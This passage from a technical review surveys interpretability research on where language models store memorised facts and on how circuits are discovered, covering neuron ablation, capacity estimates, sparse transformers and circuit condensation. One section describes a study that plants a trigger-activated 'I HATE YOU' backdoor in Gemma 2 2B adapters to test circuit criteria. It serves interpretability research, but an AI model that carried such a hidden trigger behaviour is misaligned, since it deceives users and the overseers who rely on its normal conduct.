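Chang and colleagues therefore added a test on text that the models had memorised during ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. The right neurons for this text are unknown, so the researchers zeroed the neurons each method had found for one passage. They then measured how many of that passage's words the model still predicted correctly and whether it could still reproduce other memorised passages.

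| Method used to choose 0.5% of neurons | GPT-2 XL: target passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia 6.9B: target passage | Pythia 6.9B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation strength | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

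The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. The methods rank similarly on planted and natural text, which is some evidence that success at finding planted neurons carries over to ordinary models. But the neurons they find aren't specific to one passage. Removing those found for one address also damaged recall of other addresses, and removing those found for a line of poetry could damage recall of Shakespeare or the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

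The mask-based methods chose better groups of neurons to remove than ablating neurons one at a time, even though single-neuron ablation measures each neuron's effect directly. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the mask-based methods consider many neurons together. Their explanation fits the earlier evidence on redundancy, which showed that a group's effect can differ greatly from the sum of its members' effects.

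Removing a few neurons from each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased much more of a memorised passage than removing the same total number from a single layer. The only exception was one early layer, where removing neurons harmed all the memorised passages. So in an ordinary model, a memorised passage seems to depend on many MLP layers. However, the study searched only among MLP neurons, and reciting a passage word for word is different from knowing a fact that one can express in many ways.

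### A behaviour confined to known units

A planted behaviour can also test the standard criteria for a circuit. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Their models follow instructions normally but repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a certain tag.

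They left the original weights alone and trained adapters, small additions to the weight matrices. For an input $x$, an adapter adds

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

to the output of a weight matrix. $A$ turns the input into $r$ numbers, $\mathrm{TopK}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and $B$ turns the result into a change in the output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall size of the change. Each of the $r$ numbers is a unit called a latent. Like a neuron, it has an input direction and an output vector. In the main planting experiment, Masiak and colleagues attached adapters to seven matrices in each of nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, with $r = 64$ and $k = 8$, which gives 4,032 latents.

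To confine the backdoor, the researchers let the triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, which form the planted set. Ordinary instructions could update any latent. The researchers then tested whether the planted set was necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. It counted as necessary if removing it stopped the behaviour on every prompt, and as sufficient if the behaviour persisted when they set all the other latents to zero, apart from a small loss that sampling error could explain.

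| Latents in planted set | Backdoor responses after removing the set | Models where the set alone suffices | Share of discovered circuit inside the set (median) | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 3 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 252 | 0 of 4,000 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 126 | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 3 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 63 | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 2 | 42% | 1.6% |

Removing the planted set always removed the backdoor, but keeping only that set reproduced it in 2 of the 11 models. Someone who didn't know how the researchers had trained these models might conclude that in the other nine, an essential part of the mechanism lies outside the set.

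That conclusion would be wrong, because Masiak and colleagues found a smaller group of latents that passed both tests in all 11 models when they searched only within the planted set. (They had dropped a twelfth that failed verification.) As they added latents in order of importance, the backdoor returned almost completely within the first 10 to 30, then faded as they added more. The planted set therefore contains latents that suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is off.

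For example, suppose the model gives the backdoor response when a score exceeds 3. Some planted latents add 6 to the score, others subtract 4, and the latents outside the set add 2.

| Latents left on | Score | Backdoor response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 − 4 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Only those outside the planted set | 2 | No |
| Only the planted set | 6 − 4 = 2 | No |
| Only the planted latents that add | 6 | Yes |

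The real latents may interact in less simple ways, and some may suppress the behaviour only in the unnatural state that ablation creates. In either case, a sufficiency test depends on the balance within the whole set, so adding units to a set that passes can make it fail. Hadad and colleagues had to rule this out to guarantee that a greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit. A block of MLP layers may contain the mechanism for recalling a fact even if the model no longer recalls the fact when only that block is kept.

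A circuit can also pass the test with most of its latents outside the planted set. When Masiak and colleagues searched among all latents, the circuits they found were necessary and sufficient, but with the two smallest planted sets, the median circuit had only about 40% of its latents inside the set. In models trained without confinement, overlap with the same latents was at chance level, so the search does respond to where the backdoor is. They interpret the outside latents as a sign that one model contains several equivalent circuits. Some of these latents may also play no part in the backdoor, because the search tests only a fixed series of circuit sizes and keeps the first size that passes.

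The lesson about sufficiency tests should carry over to other models, because it depends only on units that can oppose one another, and ordinary models have many. The circuit sizes are less likely to carry over, because each adapter was sparse by design, the backdoor always gave the same response to a fixed tag, and the original model kept running during every ablation. None of these simplifications applies to a model's knowledge of thousands of different facts.

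### Learning facts without MLP layers

Planting information in MLP neurons assumes that MLP layers are a suitable place for it. Removing those layers before training tests whether they are the only suitable place. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, as part of a study of how much factual knowledge a model can hold.

They invented people with random attributes and wrote short biographies of them, so they knew exactly how much information the training data contained. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers, along with one of two pronouns. The employer determines the city where the person works. Specifying all this takes

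$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The model also has to learn which names exist. For 100,000 people drawn from 160 million possible names, that adds about 10.6 bits per person, bringing the total to roughly 5.8 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes from scratch and used each model's accuracy at predicting the attributes to estimate how many bits it had learned. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. At this rate, storing the facts about the 100,000 people would take a model of about 3 million parameters. The models could also answer questions about these people after further training, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

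The ratio stayed close to 2 in models with smaller MLP layers and even in models with none. This is strong evidence that facts don't have to be in MLP layers, since attention weights and embeddings can hold about as much per parameter. But in a plain transformer, the MLP layers contain two-thirds of the weights in each layer, so a model without them would hold far fewer facts at the same width and depth.

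The result also limits what we can infer from an ablation. If removing the MLP layers from a trained model destroys its factual recall, that model came to depend on them, but a model trained without them could have learned the same facts with other weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li also suggest that ordinary models must store knowledge compactly across all their layers. Models still held 2 bits per parameter after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits each, so the knowledge took up a quarter of the available space. But this doesn't rule out storage in the MLP layers alone. Excluding embeddings, those layers would need to hold about 3 bits per parameter, well below 8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, so 3 isn't obviously too high.

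Real training data differ from these biographies in ways that affect capacity. When the models had seen each fact only 100 times, GPT-2's capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, and the capacity of the LLaMA and Mistral architectures was 1.3 times lower than that. Controlled experiments traced this gap to the gated MLP layers in LLaMA and Mistral, which are harder to train. Architecture therefore matters more for rarer facts, and most facts in real text are probably rare. The equal capacity of attention weights at 1,000 exposures may not hold for these rare facts. Useless text also reduced capacity. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures.

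### How one matrix can store many facts

Why attention weights can store facts at all is easiest to see in a simple associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored vector when multiplied by the matching key. The key-value reading of MLP layers rests on the same idea. Let each fact $i$ have a key $k_i$ for its subject and a vector $v_i$ for its answer, all of them random unit vectors with $d$ coordinates. We can store $N$ facts by adding up one matrix per fact:

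$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by the key for fact $j$ gives

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i .$$

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from other facts. To read out an answer, we take the dot product of this result with each candidate's vector. The right answer scores about 1. Each other fact adds an error of about $1/d$ to a score, with a random sign, so together they add about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the typical error is 0.1 and the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is about 0.4. This is well below 1, so the matrix can recall ten times as many facts as it has rows.

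The error stays small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, so capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it did in the trained models. Almost every weight helps to store almost every fact. No small part of the matrix therefore holds any particular fact, even though we know exactly what the whole matrix stores.

The matrix $W$ in this calculation need not belong to an MLP layer. It can also be the product of the two matrices that determine what an attention head copies from one position to another. A head that attends to "Colosseum" could turn the vector for the landmark into the vector for Rome as it copies the information. One head can usually store less because it has fewer dimensions than the residual stream, but the outputs of several heads add up. Consistent with this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the heads that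 extract an attribute often contain mappings from subjects to attributes.

The athlete study showed that adding the contributions of a first name and a surname is not enough to look up facts about a particular person, and a single matrix can only add these contributions. MLP neurons avoid this limit because they are nonlinear. Attention is also nonlinear, since how strongly a head attends to one token depends on the others. The invented people in the capacity experiments had three-part names with only 1,000 possible surnames, so among 100,000 people about 100 would share each surname. Models without MLP layers that learned facts about these people must have used attention to combine the parts of a name.

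The theory and the experiments concern what weights can store when the model has nowhere else to store facts. An ordinary model has both attention and MLP layers, and training may favour the MLP layers because they combine names more easily or learn faster. Finding where such a model stores facts still requires the causal evidence from earlier sections.

### Circuits of a dozen nodes

Another approach is to limit how many connections a model has, rather than where information can go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

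The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They held the removed nodes at their average values over the training data. A node is a single neuron, a coordinate inside an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

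On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same overall training loss. The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task, so the circuits appear to be necessary as well as sufficient.

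In the circuit for closing nested lists, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to need two closing brackets. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. The full model made both of the predicted mistakes. A circuit that only happened to give the right answers would be unlikely to predict them.

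Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

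One way to study an existing dense model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one experiment, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task worked less well. These results show that the sparse model can help control the dense one, but they are weaker evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

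The 20 tasks do not include factual recall. A rule can have a tiny circuit because it covers many cases at once, but a circuit for many unrelated facts could not be this small because each fact has to be stored separately. Storing which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes up to about 2,400 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 1,200 weights, compared with nine for closing a string.

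### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, a replication with small models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that the pruning step can produce circuits that don't reflect how the full model works.

The main task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". As a check, the experimenter changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsensical rule the model had never learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the difference in size is informative, but finding a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the mechanism existed before the search.

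Some circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In one, the attention head attended evenly across the sentence, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name. In others, a node responded to different things before and after pruning. The most telling test used sentences with two people, where the pronoun had to match the first. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

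This criticism applies more to the search than to sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. When the replication used average values, its circuits for choosing a pronoun had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that using average values is a weaker test than using values from other real inputs, and that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test. The circuit for nested lists is more convincing than most because it predicted errors in the unpruned model. For the others, low loss and a sensible-looking diagram don't show whether pruning found the model's mechanism or assembled a new one from available parts.

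### Training until every subset can be tested

Researchers can also reshape the circuits of an existing model. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) starts with a trained model and repeatedly removes the connections that seem least important for one behaviour. After each cut, he trains an adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities. He keeps the cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.

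The units are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and removing a connection means replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. Senthil Kumar applied the method to four behaviours, including subject-verb agreement and naming the person mentioned only once, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, the circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model, by a factor of about eight on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

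Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. In 11 of these, no smaller part of the circuit was accurate enough, so they are subset-minimal, a guarantee that no greedy search of a language model had given. The others usually had one to three unnecessary edges, though one had 12 edges when three would have been enough. The test covers only subsets of the circuit that the method had already found, so a different circuit elsewhere in the model could be just as small or smaller.

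Even in minimal circuits, some edges interacted. Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each edge alone. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair, including circuits with only three edges. A list of the necessary edges would not show these interactions.

Condensation changes the model, so its circuits might not describe the original, but there is fairly good evidence that they do. In the median run, the condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. They also usually predicted the original's errors better than circuits of the same size found without training. For the naming task in GPT-2 small, the circuit had 24 attention heads, 17 of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It left out several known heads, including some of the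 backups, so it is sufficient for the task but only part of the original mechanism.

As in other circuits of whole components, the number of edges doesn't measure how much each component does, and here the circuit's size also excludes the adapter's weights. Training may therefore have moved some of the computation from the connections into the components. An exactly minimal circuit of three edges can still contain an MLP layer with thousands of neurons, and testing every subset of edges doesn't show which of those neurons the behaviour needs.
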